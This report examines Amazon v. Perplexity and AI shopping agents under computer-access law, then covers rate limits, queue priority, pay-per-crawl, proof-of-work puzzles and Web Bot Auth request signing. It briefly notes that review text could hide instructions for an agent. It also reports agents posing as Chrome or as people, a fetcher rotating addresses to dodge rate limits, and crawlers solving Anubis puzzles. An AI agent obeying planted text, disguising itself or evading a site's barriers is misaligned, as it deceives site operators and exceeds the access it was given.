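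The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might have committed a crime by helping it.

California's statute defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes access. The court rejected the state claim for the same reason as the federal one. This part of the ruling is easier to dispute, because an instruction from Perplexity's servers causes the browser to send Amazon a request, even if the user asked for the purchase.

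Amazon also had weak evidence of harm. It argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court found this abstract and was not persuaded by Amazon's security concerns either, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

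The court limited its holding to access under these statutes, on the facts before it, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It did not address whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and it confirmed in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the judges estimated Amazon's chances of winning but did not finally decide the case.

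### What Amazon can still do

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit "something its own servers contradicted." The August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's, so proof that they did would make the hacking claim viable again.

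Lawyers who have analysed the ruling list several other claims that a website might bring. Each has its own difficulty when applied to Comet.

| Claim | Why it might fit | Difficulty for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Amazon's conditions restrict agents | The conditions on agents address Amazon's users, so Amazon must show that they also bind Perplexity |
| Interference with contract | Perplexity supplies a tool that leads customers to break those conditions | Amazon must show that the breach harmed it |
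| Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) | Comet uses Amazon's servers against its wishes | California law requires harm to the servers or their working |
| Circumventing a technical barrier | Comet allegedly got around the August 2025 barrier | The barrier must control access to a copyrighted work |

Amazon's conditions apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent," as IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out. The customer is therefore more obviously in breach of contract than Perplexity. Amazon could close that customer's account, but it has little to gain by punishing people for buying from it.

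Law professor Eric Goldman asks in comments on McCarthy's post whether Amazon could also bring computer access claims against users, now that the court has found that they are the ones accessing its site. Such a claim looks weak because customers are allowed to access their own accounts, and violating a condition on how they use an account is different from accessing it without permission.

The ruling removes one legal penalty for Perplexity, but it doesn't give anyone a right to send an agent that Amazon must serve. Amazon may still build a better barrier, and Perplexity may try to get past it, though it would risk liability under the other claims.

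### Earlier cases on unwanted visitors

*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) concerned the load on a website's servers. Bidder's Edge ran a crawler that copied auction listings so that people could compare several sites. It made about 100,000 requests a day to eBay, which eBay estimated was at most about 1.5% of the load on its listing servers. The judge granted an injunction for trespass to chattels anyway, largely because he expected other companies to copy Bidder's Edge, and together they could slow the site for eBay's customers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win by requiring actual harm to the computer system. The load argument is weak against an assistant that makes roughly the requests its user would have made by hand, but stronger if the assistant makes many more.

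*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was Amazon's best precedent. Power Ventures combined people's social media accounts on one site, using login details they had given it, and carried on after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that a website can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with it. The judges compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw that person out despite the friend's permission. The same reasoning seems to cover Comet if Perplexity is the one accessing Amazon. The 2016 court had mostly assumed that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook. The court in Amazon's case examined that assumption and found that it did not hold for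 Perplexity, drawing partly on a 2022 ruling about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages is not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. This didn't settle Amazon's case because customers' accounts are behind a password. The end of the dispute is more useful to Amazon because it shows that a company can win on the CFAA and still lose on contract. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. hiQ then consented to a final judgment that required it to pay $500,000 in damages and permanently stop both practices.

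*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) involved a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in an official database for money. The Supreme Court held that a person who may use a database doesn't commit a crime under the CFAA by using it for a forbidden purpose. They exceed their access only by entering an area off limits to them, such as a restricted file or folder. The Ninth Circuit took from this case the idea that accessing a computer means entering it. The broader lesson that breaking a rule about use isn't hacking also helps Perplexity.

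### The case for letting Amazon refuse

Security is Amazon's most serious concern. An assistant inside an account has access to past orders and can spend money, and Comet sends screenshots to another company. It also reads product descriptions and reviews written by strangers, who could hide instructions in them. If an order goes wrong, the customer is likely to complain to Amazon first. The judges found Amazon's security evidence unconvincing, but they considered only the record before them, and better evidence might show a real danger.

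Amazon also wants agents labeled because of advertising. Companies pay for clicks on sponsored products to reach people. If an assistant clicks one while comparing headphones, the advertiser may pay even though no person saw the ad, and Amazon can't refund the click unless it knows that software made it. Disguised agents could therefore do something close to click fraud without anyone intending it.

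Amazon also earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its total revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Perplexity accuses it of defending "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with." Amazon may want to protect both its advertisers from false clicks and its own ad revenue, but only the second motive calls for keeping assistants out, since a label would address the false clicks.

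Amazon's third argument is that a shop may decide how it sells. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that lists a restaurant's menu and sells its food to the public better than it fits a customer who sends a friend to collect dinner. Comet's assistant is like the friend in that it acts for a single customer in that customer's account, but like the app in that Perplexity runs the same service for all its users.

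Amazon could require the assistant to carry a label without banning it. Perplexity would have less reason to disguise the assistant if Amazon agreed to use the label only to filter advertising clicks and check for fraud. Amazon hasn't offered such a deal, and under the August ruling it can't use the CFAA to force Perplexity to accept worse terms.

### The case for the user's choice

Perplexity compares the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. Nobody thinks Apple has visited Amazon when Safari does this. Amazon answers that Safari doesn't choose the product, and it quotes Perplexity's own description of the assistant as an efficient human shopper. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the comparison holds. The comparison seems right for the final click but wrong for the search, because choosing between forty pairs of headphones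 is most of what a shopper does.

The competition argument depends on that choosing. Amazon decides what appears on its pages, including sponsored products, and has its own shopping assistants. An outside assistant can ignore the sponsored products and might find the same headphones cheaper elsewhere. If Amazon can exclude every assistant except its own, customers lose that check on Amazon. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had installed, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The danger grows with the size of the shop, because customers who dislike a small shop's policy can easily go elsewhere.

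The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute told the court that Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and research in the public interest (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*). Suppose a newspaper investigates a platform by building a browser extension that volunteers use to record the prices or political ads they are shown. On Amazon's theory, the platform could in effect decide whether the investigation is criminal. If it sent the newspaper a letter withdrawing permission, the next volunteer to open the extension might be helping to commit a federal crime.

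This is a strong argument against using the CFAA but a much weaker one against ordinary contract claims, which carry no threat of prison. Contract terms still cause problems of their own. Goldman warns that people could face legal trouble for everyday browsing if they had to research the rules of every site they visit. He also accepts that website operators need some power to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more than they need.

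### An agent left alone for a week

The August ruling concerned a user who directs the assistant, and the court noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently." Suppose instead that someone tells an agent on Monday to buy a certain pushchair when the price falls below $200, then leaves the computer on and goes on holiday. The agent buys it at 3 a.m. on Saturday.

The browser still runs on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers have no direct contact with Amazon's, so under the court's main reasoning the user is the one visiting the site. But the user has given only one instruction all week, while Perplexity's servers have sent thousands. Cooley notes that a court could find that the company itself accessed the site if the agent had more autonomy or the company had more control.

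Who learns of Amazon's objection would probably matter. A shopper at the screen can read a notice telling the agent to leave, and can then decide what to do. When the shopper is away, the notice appears in a screenshot that goes to Perplexity, which picks the next click. Perplexity would then struggle to argue that only the user had chosen to carry on.

The outcome may also depend on how specific the user's instruction was, because the CFAA covers only intentional access. A user who asks for a pushchair from Amazon clearly intends the agent to go there, but one who asks for the cheapest pushchair anywhere may never have thought of the shop where the agent logs in. In that case, a court might find that neither the user nor the company behind the agent intended the visit.

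An unattended agent can also visit far more often than a person. One that checks the price every five minutes loads the page 2,016 times a week, and a million of them would send more than 3,300 requests a second. Each visit might count as its user's own, but together they would give Amazon the kind of complaint that eBay had about crawlers.

### An agent that logs in from the operator's servers

Meta's personal agent, Muse, is a real example of the other variation. According to TechSpot, it runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and keeps the user's login details in secure storage there. Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on September 20, 2026. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it.

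Muse's requests come from a computer that Meta runs, so a case against Meta would lack the fact that saved Perplexity. It would look much more like *Power Ventures*, in which an outside company used shared passwords after the website had told it to stop. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use.

Meta could still argue that the virtual machine is in effect the user's computer, located in Meta's building. Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, a television company that stored recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. A court could treat a rented computer the same way, but *Power Ventures* is about the CFAA and binds judges in the Ninth Circuit, while the Cablevision decision came from another circuit and another area of law.

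| Arrangement | Computer that contacts Amazon | Account | Who probably accesses Amazon under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet with the user directing it | User's | User's | The user, by the August ruling |
| Comet left alone for a week | User's | User's | Probably the user, but less clearly |
| Agent in the operator's cloud | Operator's | User's | Probably the operator |
| "Buy with Pro" | Probably the operator's | Operator's | The operator |

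Amazon can receive exactly the same order from the same customer through any of the first three. It seems odd for a possible crime to depend on where the browser runs, and companies can design their products around that distinction. The browser's location does affect one risk, though. If a cloud operator stores passwords for millions of people, a single break-in could expose all of them, whereas a browser on the user's computer can keep the password there. A law written for agents could regulate password storage directly and let engineers decide where the browser runs.

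## Rate limits, queues and prices for shared servers

Even a website that has to admit agents can answer only a limited number of requests at a time. It can cap how many requests each client sends, choose whom to serve first, or charge for requests.

### How a token bucket works

Many rate limits use a token bucket, which is a running count of the requests a client may still send. A bucket might hold at most 10 tokens and gain one a second. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

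| Time | Tokens available | Requests | Result | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 12 | 10 served, 2 refused | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 1 | Served | 2 |
| 5 seconds | 4 | 6 | 4 served, 2 refused | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 10 (5 of the 15 new tokens don't fit) | 2 | Both served | 8 |

The bucket's size sets the largest burst, and the refill rate sets the long-run rate of requests. A client can send at most 10 + *t* requests in any *t* seconds, or 70 in a minute. Someone who opens a page with eight pictures, and so sends nine requests at once, won't notice the limit. An agent that reloads a page five times a second runs out of tokens after two and a half seconds, and the server then refuses four in five of its requests.

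A cruder limit counts requests in each clock minute. With a cap of 60, a client can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The token bucket would allow no more than 12 in those two seconds.

### Telling a client to slow down

A web server usually refuses an excess request with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) added to the web's standards. The server may include a Retry-After header with the time to wait. In Nottingham and Fielding's example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and asks anyone who exceeds that to wait an hour. They note that sending refusals also takes work, so a server flooded with requests may do better to drop the connection. A client can ignore Retry-After, as some AI companies' fetchers do.

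A 429 arrives only once the client has gone over the limit. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two headers that would warn it earlier. A server might send these with an ordinary page:

```
RateLimit-Policy: "minute";q=60;w=60
RateLimit: "minute";r=12;t=20
```

The first line gives the policy, a quota of 60 requests per 60-second window. The second shows that this client has 12 requests left for the next 20 seconds, so it could send one every 1.7 seconds and avoid a refusal. Many sites already send their own headers of this kind, but a figure may mean seconds, milliseconds or a date, depending on the site. A programmer who works with one site can look up the format, but an agent that visits thousands of sites needs a standard.

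The headers can themselves cause surges in traffic. If every client's quota resets at 18:00, the clients may all come back then, so the draft suggests varying the reset times slightly. It also gives the example of a policy that allows 10,000 requests per 1,000 seconds, an average of ten a second. If the server reports 10,000 requests left for the next 10 seconds, a client that divides the first number by the second will send 1,000 requests a second.

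The proposal for rate-limit header fields in HTTP is still a draft after more than seven years. Polli set out an early version in *Rate-Limit Header Fields for HTTP* in August 2019. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue found the design sound but marked the document "Not Ready" because of many small problems. The next draft came out in May 2026 and was valid until November 24.

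### Letting people go first

A token bucket limits each client's request rate separately. When thousands of clients stay within their limits but together use nearly all of a server's capacity, the server still has to select whose request to handle next.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and people send it 20 a second while agents send 70. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, each request waits an average of 90 milliseconds before the server starts on it. The server could instead handle people's requests first and agents' requests only when no person is waiting.

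| | Agents send 70 a second | Agents send 79 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, first come, first served | 90 ms | 990 ms |
| People, with priority | 11 ms | 12 ms |
| Agents, when people have priority | 113 ms | 1,240 ms |

These figures come from a standard queueing model. Requests arrive at random, the time to handle one follows an exponential distribution, and the priority is non-preemptive, meaning that the server finishes the request in hand before it takes the next. Let *μ* be the number of requests the server can handle per second, *ρ* the share of that capacity in use, and *ρ*ₚ the share that people use. A new request first waits for the one in hand, which takes *R* = *ρ*/*μ* on average, counting zero when the server is idle. The average waits are then:

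- *R*/(1 − *ρ*) for everyone, first come, first served
- *R*/(1 − *ρ*ₚ) for people with priority
- *R*/((1 − *ρ*ₚ)(1 − *ρ*)) for agents behind them

With 90 requests a second, *R* is 0.9 × 10 = 9 milliseconds. People wait 9/0.8, or about 11 milliseconds, and agents wait 9/(0.8 × 0.1), or about 113 milliseconds.

Giving people priority adds no capacity, and the average wait over all requests is still 90 milliseconds. But people make fewer requests than agents, so each of their requests waits 79 milliseconds less, while each agent request waits only 23 milliseconds more. Agents can affect people's wait only through *R*, which never exceeds 10 milliseconds, so people wait at most 12.5 milliseconds however many agents arrive. Hardly anyone would notice the difference at 70 agent requests a second, but at 79 a person would notice the delay from a shared queue on every click.

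An agent that passes as a person cuts its wait from 113 milliseconds to 11. If half the agents do this, people wait 20 milliseconds and honest agents wait 200, so the disguise mostly delays the agents that identify themselves. A priority rule therefore needs a way to check who sent each request, such as requiring signed requests.

### Starvation and reserved shares

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and serves people before agents. If a news event raises people's requests to 98 a second, agents get the remaining two. If people send 100 or more, agents get none, which engineers call starvation. This can hurt people too, since a blind person may be using an agent because the site's own pages are hard to navigate.

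The site can prevent starvation by guaranteeing agents a share, say 10 requests in every 100. During the rush, the server would then handle 90 of people's 98 requests each second, and their queue would grow by eight a second. After a minute, 480 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait over five seconds. A small share is enough to prevent starvation, and the site could shrink it in an emergency.

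Each group must also be able to use any capacity the other leaves idle. If the site split the server permanently, with 25 requests a second for people and 75 for agents, people sending 20 a second would wait 160 milliseconds and agents sending 70 would wait 187. Both would wait longer than in the shared queue, because one part of the server would often be idle while requests waited for the other.

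### What a limit should count

All of these limits require a unit to count, and the standard that defines the 429 code lets the site choose it. Each of the usual units can be evaded, and each hurts some innocent people.

| Unit | How a client evades it | Who suffers unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Spreads requests over many addresses | People who share an address, for example on a campus or mobile network |
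| Key or account | Opens more accounts | Readers who don't want to register |
| Operator | Hides its name or uses several | Customers of a popular assistant, who share one allowance |
| Person | Borrows other people's names | Heavy but honest users, and people who can't prove who they are |

Counting requests by IP address is the easiest way to enforce a rate limit, but also the weakest. In tests by Chen and colleagues, xAI's fetcher used a new address for nearly every request, so even a limit of two requests per address would have stopped few of them.

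Counting requests by operator is harder to evade if the site can verify the operator, but it can let one user crowd out the operator's other users. Suppose a site allows an AI company 50 requests a second. Forty of the company's users each send one request a second, and another user's agent sends 200. If the site picks from these at random, it serves about eight of the 40 users and 42 requests from the heavy user. If it instead divides the allowance equally among users and gives any unused share to those who need more, it serves all 40 and has 10 requests left for the heavy user.

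Only the AI company knows which requests belong to which user, so it has to divide its allowance among users itself or tell the site which requests go together. The RateLimit draft allows for this with a "partition key", a label for the allowance that a request uses up. A site can set allowances by user, by application or by a combination. A combination would be sensible, with a cap on the company's total requests to protect the server and equal shares within that cap to protect the company's users.

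### arXiv's two papers a month

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried counting submissions by person. Its scarce resource is volunteer moderators' time. Few people used to write papers fast enough to swamp the moderators, who used their discretion to limit those who did. Monthly submissions then nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

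A small proportion of authors caused much of the burden. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that these authors were submitting many low-quality papers, and that other people's papers could wait "for days or weeks as a result" (quoted in Gault, 2026).

Since October 1, 2026, each person may submit two papers per calendar month. The count covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits, according to a summary of the rules on Mastodon (theHigherGeometer, 2026). An older limit of three active submissions at a time still applies. The monthly limit alone would let an author submit four papers in two days around the end of a month, but the older limit allows only three to be waiting at once.

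The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Ten co-authors could each submit two papers a month, for a total of 20. The cap is harder on a researcher working alone, who has to wait until the next month after two rejections.

A cap per person also fails if people can easily create fake identities. arXiv had already made that harder in January 2026, when it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

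arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The record doesn't show that the cap failed, because the cap affects only people who submit more than two papers a month, and the total might have grown faster without it. A better test of the cap would be whether ordinary papers now reach a moderator sooner.

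### When some requests cost more

Even an accurate count of requests can misstate the load on a server, because some requests cost far more to serve than others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots therefore caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as people did. People tend to read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres close to readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which Wikimedia has to serve from its core data centres at greater cost.

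Wikimedia's bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. This left less capacity for sudden surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour.

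GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has to handle agents run by its own customers. One pull request, a proposal to change a project's code, can involve a dozen systems, including storage, search and notifications. In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided to design for 30 times its scale at the time, mainly because of the rapid growth of agents. According to *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), commits, or saved changes to code, peaked at 1.4 billion a month, compared with about 1 billion in all of 2025.

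Some of GitHub's outages had other causes. On February 9, a database that handles logins became overloaded after engineers shortened a cache's refresh interval from 12 hours to two. A botnet attack probably overloaded its search system in April. The link to growth is clearer in August, when a new traffic peak led to an outage, according to *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026). GitHub (2026) counted nine incidents of degraded performance in May, and *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) counted eight in October. These counts include incidents from all causes, so they don't measure how much of the trouble came from agents.

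GitHub's main response has been to build more capacity, which is very effective at shortening a queue. In the earlier example, a server that could handle 200 requests a second instead of 100 would cut the shared wait at 99 requests a second from 990 milliseconds to 5. GitHub can recover some of the cost from customers, and it now charges by use for Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Wikimedia relies largely on donations and doesn't charge readers.

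A site can also adapt the token bucket so that a page from a nearby copy uses one token and a page from the core data centre uses five. The RateLimit draft already allows quotas on the number of requests, bytes or simultaneous requests.

### Charging by the page

In July 2025 Cloudflare began a trial of a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns the status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler can drop the request or repeat it with a header that accepts the price. If it accepts, Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site.

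If websites charged a tenth of a cent per page, for example, a company that collects a billion pages for training would pay $1 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. A university group that wanted ten million pages would owe $10,000 and might drop the project. Fetching 10 to 40 pages to answer a question would cost an assistant's operator one to four cents. Some assistants reuse their copies to answer other customers, so a site would receive one payment for many readers.

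A flat price is also a poor way to manage congestion. In the shared queue, one extra request adds a total of *λ*/(*μ* − *λ*)² seconds to everyone else's waiting time, where *λ* is the number of requests already arriving per second.

| Requests per second (capacity 100) | Total delay that one more request causes others |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds |
| 90 | 0.9 seconds |
| 99 | 99 seconds |

A price meant to protect other users should be close to zero at night and high during a rush. Crawlers can usually wait, so many would move to the quiet hours and pay almost nothing. A flat price makes more sense for a publisher that wants to be paid for its articles.

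### Charging in computing time

Proof of work requires computing time from the client, but no account or bank details. The server sends the browser a random text, and the browser tries one number after another. A fixed formula scrambles each number together with the text, and the browser stops when the result starts with enough zeros. The server can check the answer with a single calculation. Xe Iaso released Anubis, a free tool of this kind, in January 2025, after Amazon's crawler had overloaded Iaso's code server.

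If the result has to start with four zeros in base 16, the browser needs 65,536 attempts on average. Say a cheap phone makes 50,000 attempts a second and a crawler's rented machine makes 5 million. The phone's owner waits 1.3 seconds and the crawler about a hundredth of a second. At 20 cents an hour for the machine, a million solutions cost the crawler 73 cents. Making the puzzle hard enough to cost the crawler one cent per solution would keep the phone busy for five hours on each one.

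Proof of work burdens people more than the crawlers it is meant to deter. It does block many simple crawlers, because they don't run the scripts on a page and so never attempt the puzzle. This works less well as crawlers improve. In August 2025, the code host Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles set by Anubis, a proof-of-work tool. The puzzles also block archive crawlers that follow the rules and people who turn scripts off for safety.

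### A separate way in for machines

A site can also give programs separate access through an API or a bulk download. Through an API, a program checking the price of a train ticket receives a few hundred bytes instead of a page full of images and scripts. Wikimedia lets anyone download its whole text as files and sells companies a faster feed, which both reduce the load on the servers that people use.

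Many crawlers don't use the APIs that sites offer, because one program that reads ordinary pages works on every site, while each API requires its own code. This is less of an obstacle for an assistant that can read an API's instructions and write the code itself. A site can encourage API use by setting a generous rate limit on the API and a strict one on automated visits to its pages.

An API also gives the owner more control over what an agent can see and what it pays. In 2023 Reddit announced a charge of 24 cents per 1,000 API requests. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated the bill at $20 million a year and shut the app down. A shop could also omit from its API the prices or reviews that a customer's agent would need to compare products. If agents can still use the ordinary pages at a modest pace, they have an alternative when an API becomes too expensive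 or leaves too much out.

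## How agents identify themselves

Police can trace a licence plate to the car's registered owner, who may have to answer for what the car did, although the plate doesn't show who was driving. Several states require delivery robots to carry a plate for the same reason. Requests from software have no comparable identifier. The software can give any name, and its network address may belong to a cloud company that rents the same address to someone else the next week.

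*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the licence plate as an analogy for tying an agent to a person or company without making the name public. The plate works because a government issues the number, keeps a register of owners, punishes forgery and requires every driver to display a plate. Web Bot Auth, the nearest equivalent for software, gives an agent a signature that is hard to forge, but it has no official register and is voluntary.

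### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a set of draft internet standards under which an automated client signs its requests. The main draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), relies on a key pair, which is two mathematically linked codes. The operator signs with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key doesn't help them forge one.

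Suppose a company that owns the domain assistant.example runs an agent, and the agent wants a page from shop.example:

1. The company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent lists the parts of the request that it will sign. They must include the shop's domain and the location of the directory.
3. It adds the time, an expiry time, a code that identifies the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth", then signs all of this with the private key.
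4. It sends the request with three extra headers.
5. The shop's server fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the right key.
6. The server checks the signature and the expiry time, then decides how to treat the request.

A shortened request looks like this:

```
GET /headphones HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
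  created=1790000000;expires=1790000060;
  keyid="ba3e64==";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc==:
```

Signature-Agent gives the directory's location, and Signature-Input lists what the signature covers. The two times are in seconds, so this signature lasts one minute. Many websites have a company such as Cloudflare check signatures for them, and it can use one copy of a directory for all its customers.

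The server has to check that the key came from the directory named in the request. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key on its own domain and visit the shop once so that the server stores the key. The impostor could then sign a second request with the same key but name OpenAI's directory. A server that checked only for a key it had stored would attribute the request to OpenAI, and OpenAI would have no way to notice.

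Sometimes the server can't complete the check, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise websites to treat such a request as unverified rather than as having a bad signature. A single broken directory can affect every agent an operator runs, so a website that blocks all unverified requests could lock out thousands of customers.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who obtains a signed request can resend, or "replay", it until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

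A copied signature doesn't work on other websites because it covers the shop's domain. But if it covers no other detail of the request, it works on every page of the shop's site. Someone sending ten requests a second could make 864,000 requests in the operator's name before a 24-hour signature expired, but only 600 before a one-minute signature expired. The agent can also sign the page's address, which restricts a copied signature to that page.

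A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can produce new signatures. The operator's only remedy is to remove the matching public key from its directory, and websites keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory. The draft's example directory lets them keep a copy for a day.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that directory signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that this "says nothing about who operates the Agent". A website that already knows who owns the directory's domain can usually work out the operator. If the domain is unfamiliar, the signature shows only that the same client has returned, though that is enough to apply a rate limit.

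The signature doesn't show who the user is, what the agent's purpose is or whether the agent will behave well. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials, so a signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. Most requests from people and programs have no signature, so a missing one doesn't show which of the two sent the request.

An operator with a bad record can also escape it by abandoning its domain and registering another for a few dollars. Signatures therefore work best on operators with a good reputation to lose. Meunier and Major say they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

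### Agent cards

An operator could describe its agent in a public file called a Signature Agent Card, which Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose. The card can include:

- a contact address
- the agent's name in robots.txt and the instructions there that it follows
- whether a user triggers its requests or it crawls on its own
- what the operator does with the content
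- how many requests to expect, and how a website can slow the agent down

The example card commits the agent to an average of ten requests a second and a maximum of 100, and indicates that the agent responds to the "too many requests" error. Guerreiro and colleagues have not yet settled the format for these rates.

A website can check an agent's promised request rate against its own logs. If an agent that promised at most 100 requests a second sends 500, the site has good grounds to restrict it. A stated purpose is much harder to check, because the operator can do what it likes with a page once it has a copy. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes that agents sign a statement of purpose with each request and that websites issue receipts. An operator could still lie, but a publisher that later found its articles in a training set would have the signed statement as evidence.

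### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, found that only one of the 30 agents it covered, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and a list of network addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as the Chrome browser.

By April, Amazon's cloud division and Google were also signing some traffic, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). The details below come mainly from Rijo.

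| Company | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs ChatGPT Agent's requests | The Index found no other agent that did this |
| Google | Signs some requests from Google-Agent | Calls this experimental and tells websites to keep checking network addresses |
| Amazon | Signs traffic from browsers that it hosts for other companies' agents | Uses one key for the whole service, though it plans separate keys for customers |
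| Cloudflare | Signs its own requests and checks signatures for its customers | Operators must register their directory before it counts them as verified |
| Vercel, Shopify and Stytch | Have added support for the protocol | – |

Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for shopping agents on the same foundation. A shop has an unusually strong reason to check signatures if it might otherwise have to refund a fraudulent order.

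The standard is behind schedule. The IETF, which also standardised robots.txt, approved a working group for it in October 2025. The group's charter, in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set an April 2026 deadline for submitting the main specifications for approval, but the group did not adopt its first draft until September 1. By then, companies had been using the protocol for more than a year.

The charter also leaves out much of what websites want to know. It excludes identifying the end user, rating agents' reputations, defining a vocabulary for their purposes, and detecting agents that don't take part. This keeps the task manageable, but the finished standard alone won't let a shop verify that a customer sent the agent.

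### Tying an agent to a user

An operator's signature does not distinguish between its users. If one of them uses an assistant to flood a website with fake reviews, the site can block the assistant for everyone or put up with the reviews. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, called an agent ID. The website could then block only the copy that posted the reviews. If an agent created several helpers and split a harmful task among them, their IDs could also link them to that agent.

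Chan and colleagues treat linking an agent to a legal person as a separate step. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when someone has good reason to ask, as internet providers do when they give customers' details to criminal investigators. This comes closest to the licence plate, which anyone can read but only some people can trace to an owner. It also has a plate's drawbacks, since a leaked register would expose everyone in it, and whistleblowers may have good reasons not to be in one.

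An ID could also carry certificates, such as an auditor's statement that the agent deletes sensitive data after use. However, Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and TRUSTe often failed to check their policies.

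#### Delegated credentials

A delegated credential is a digital token that shows what a user has allowed an agent to do. It might let the agent spend up to $100 from the user's account on headphones before Friday. The user would not have to share a password, and the shop could reject an order for a television.

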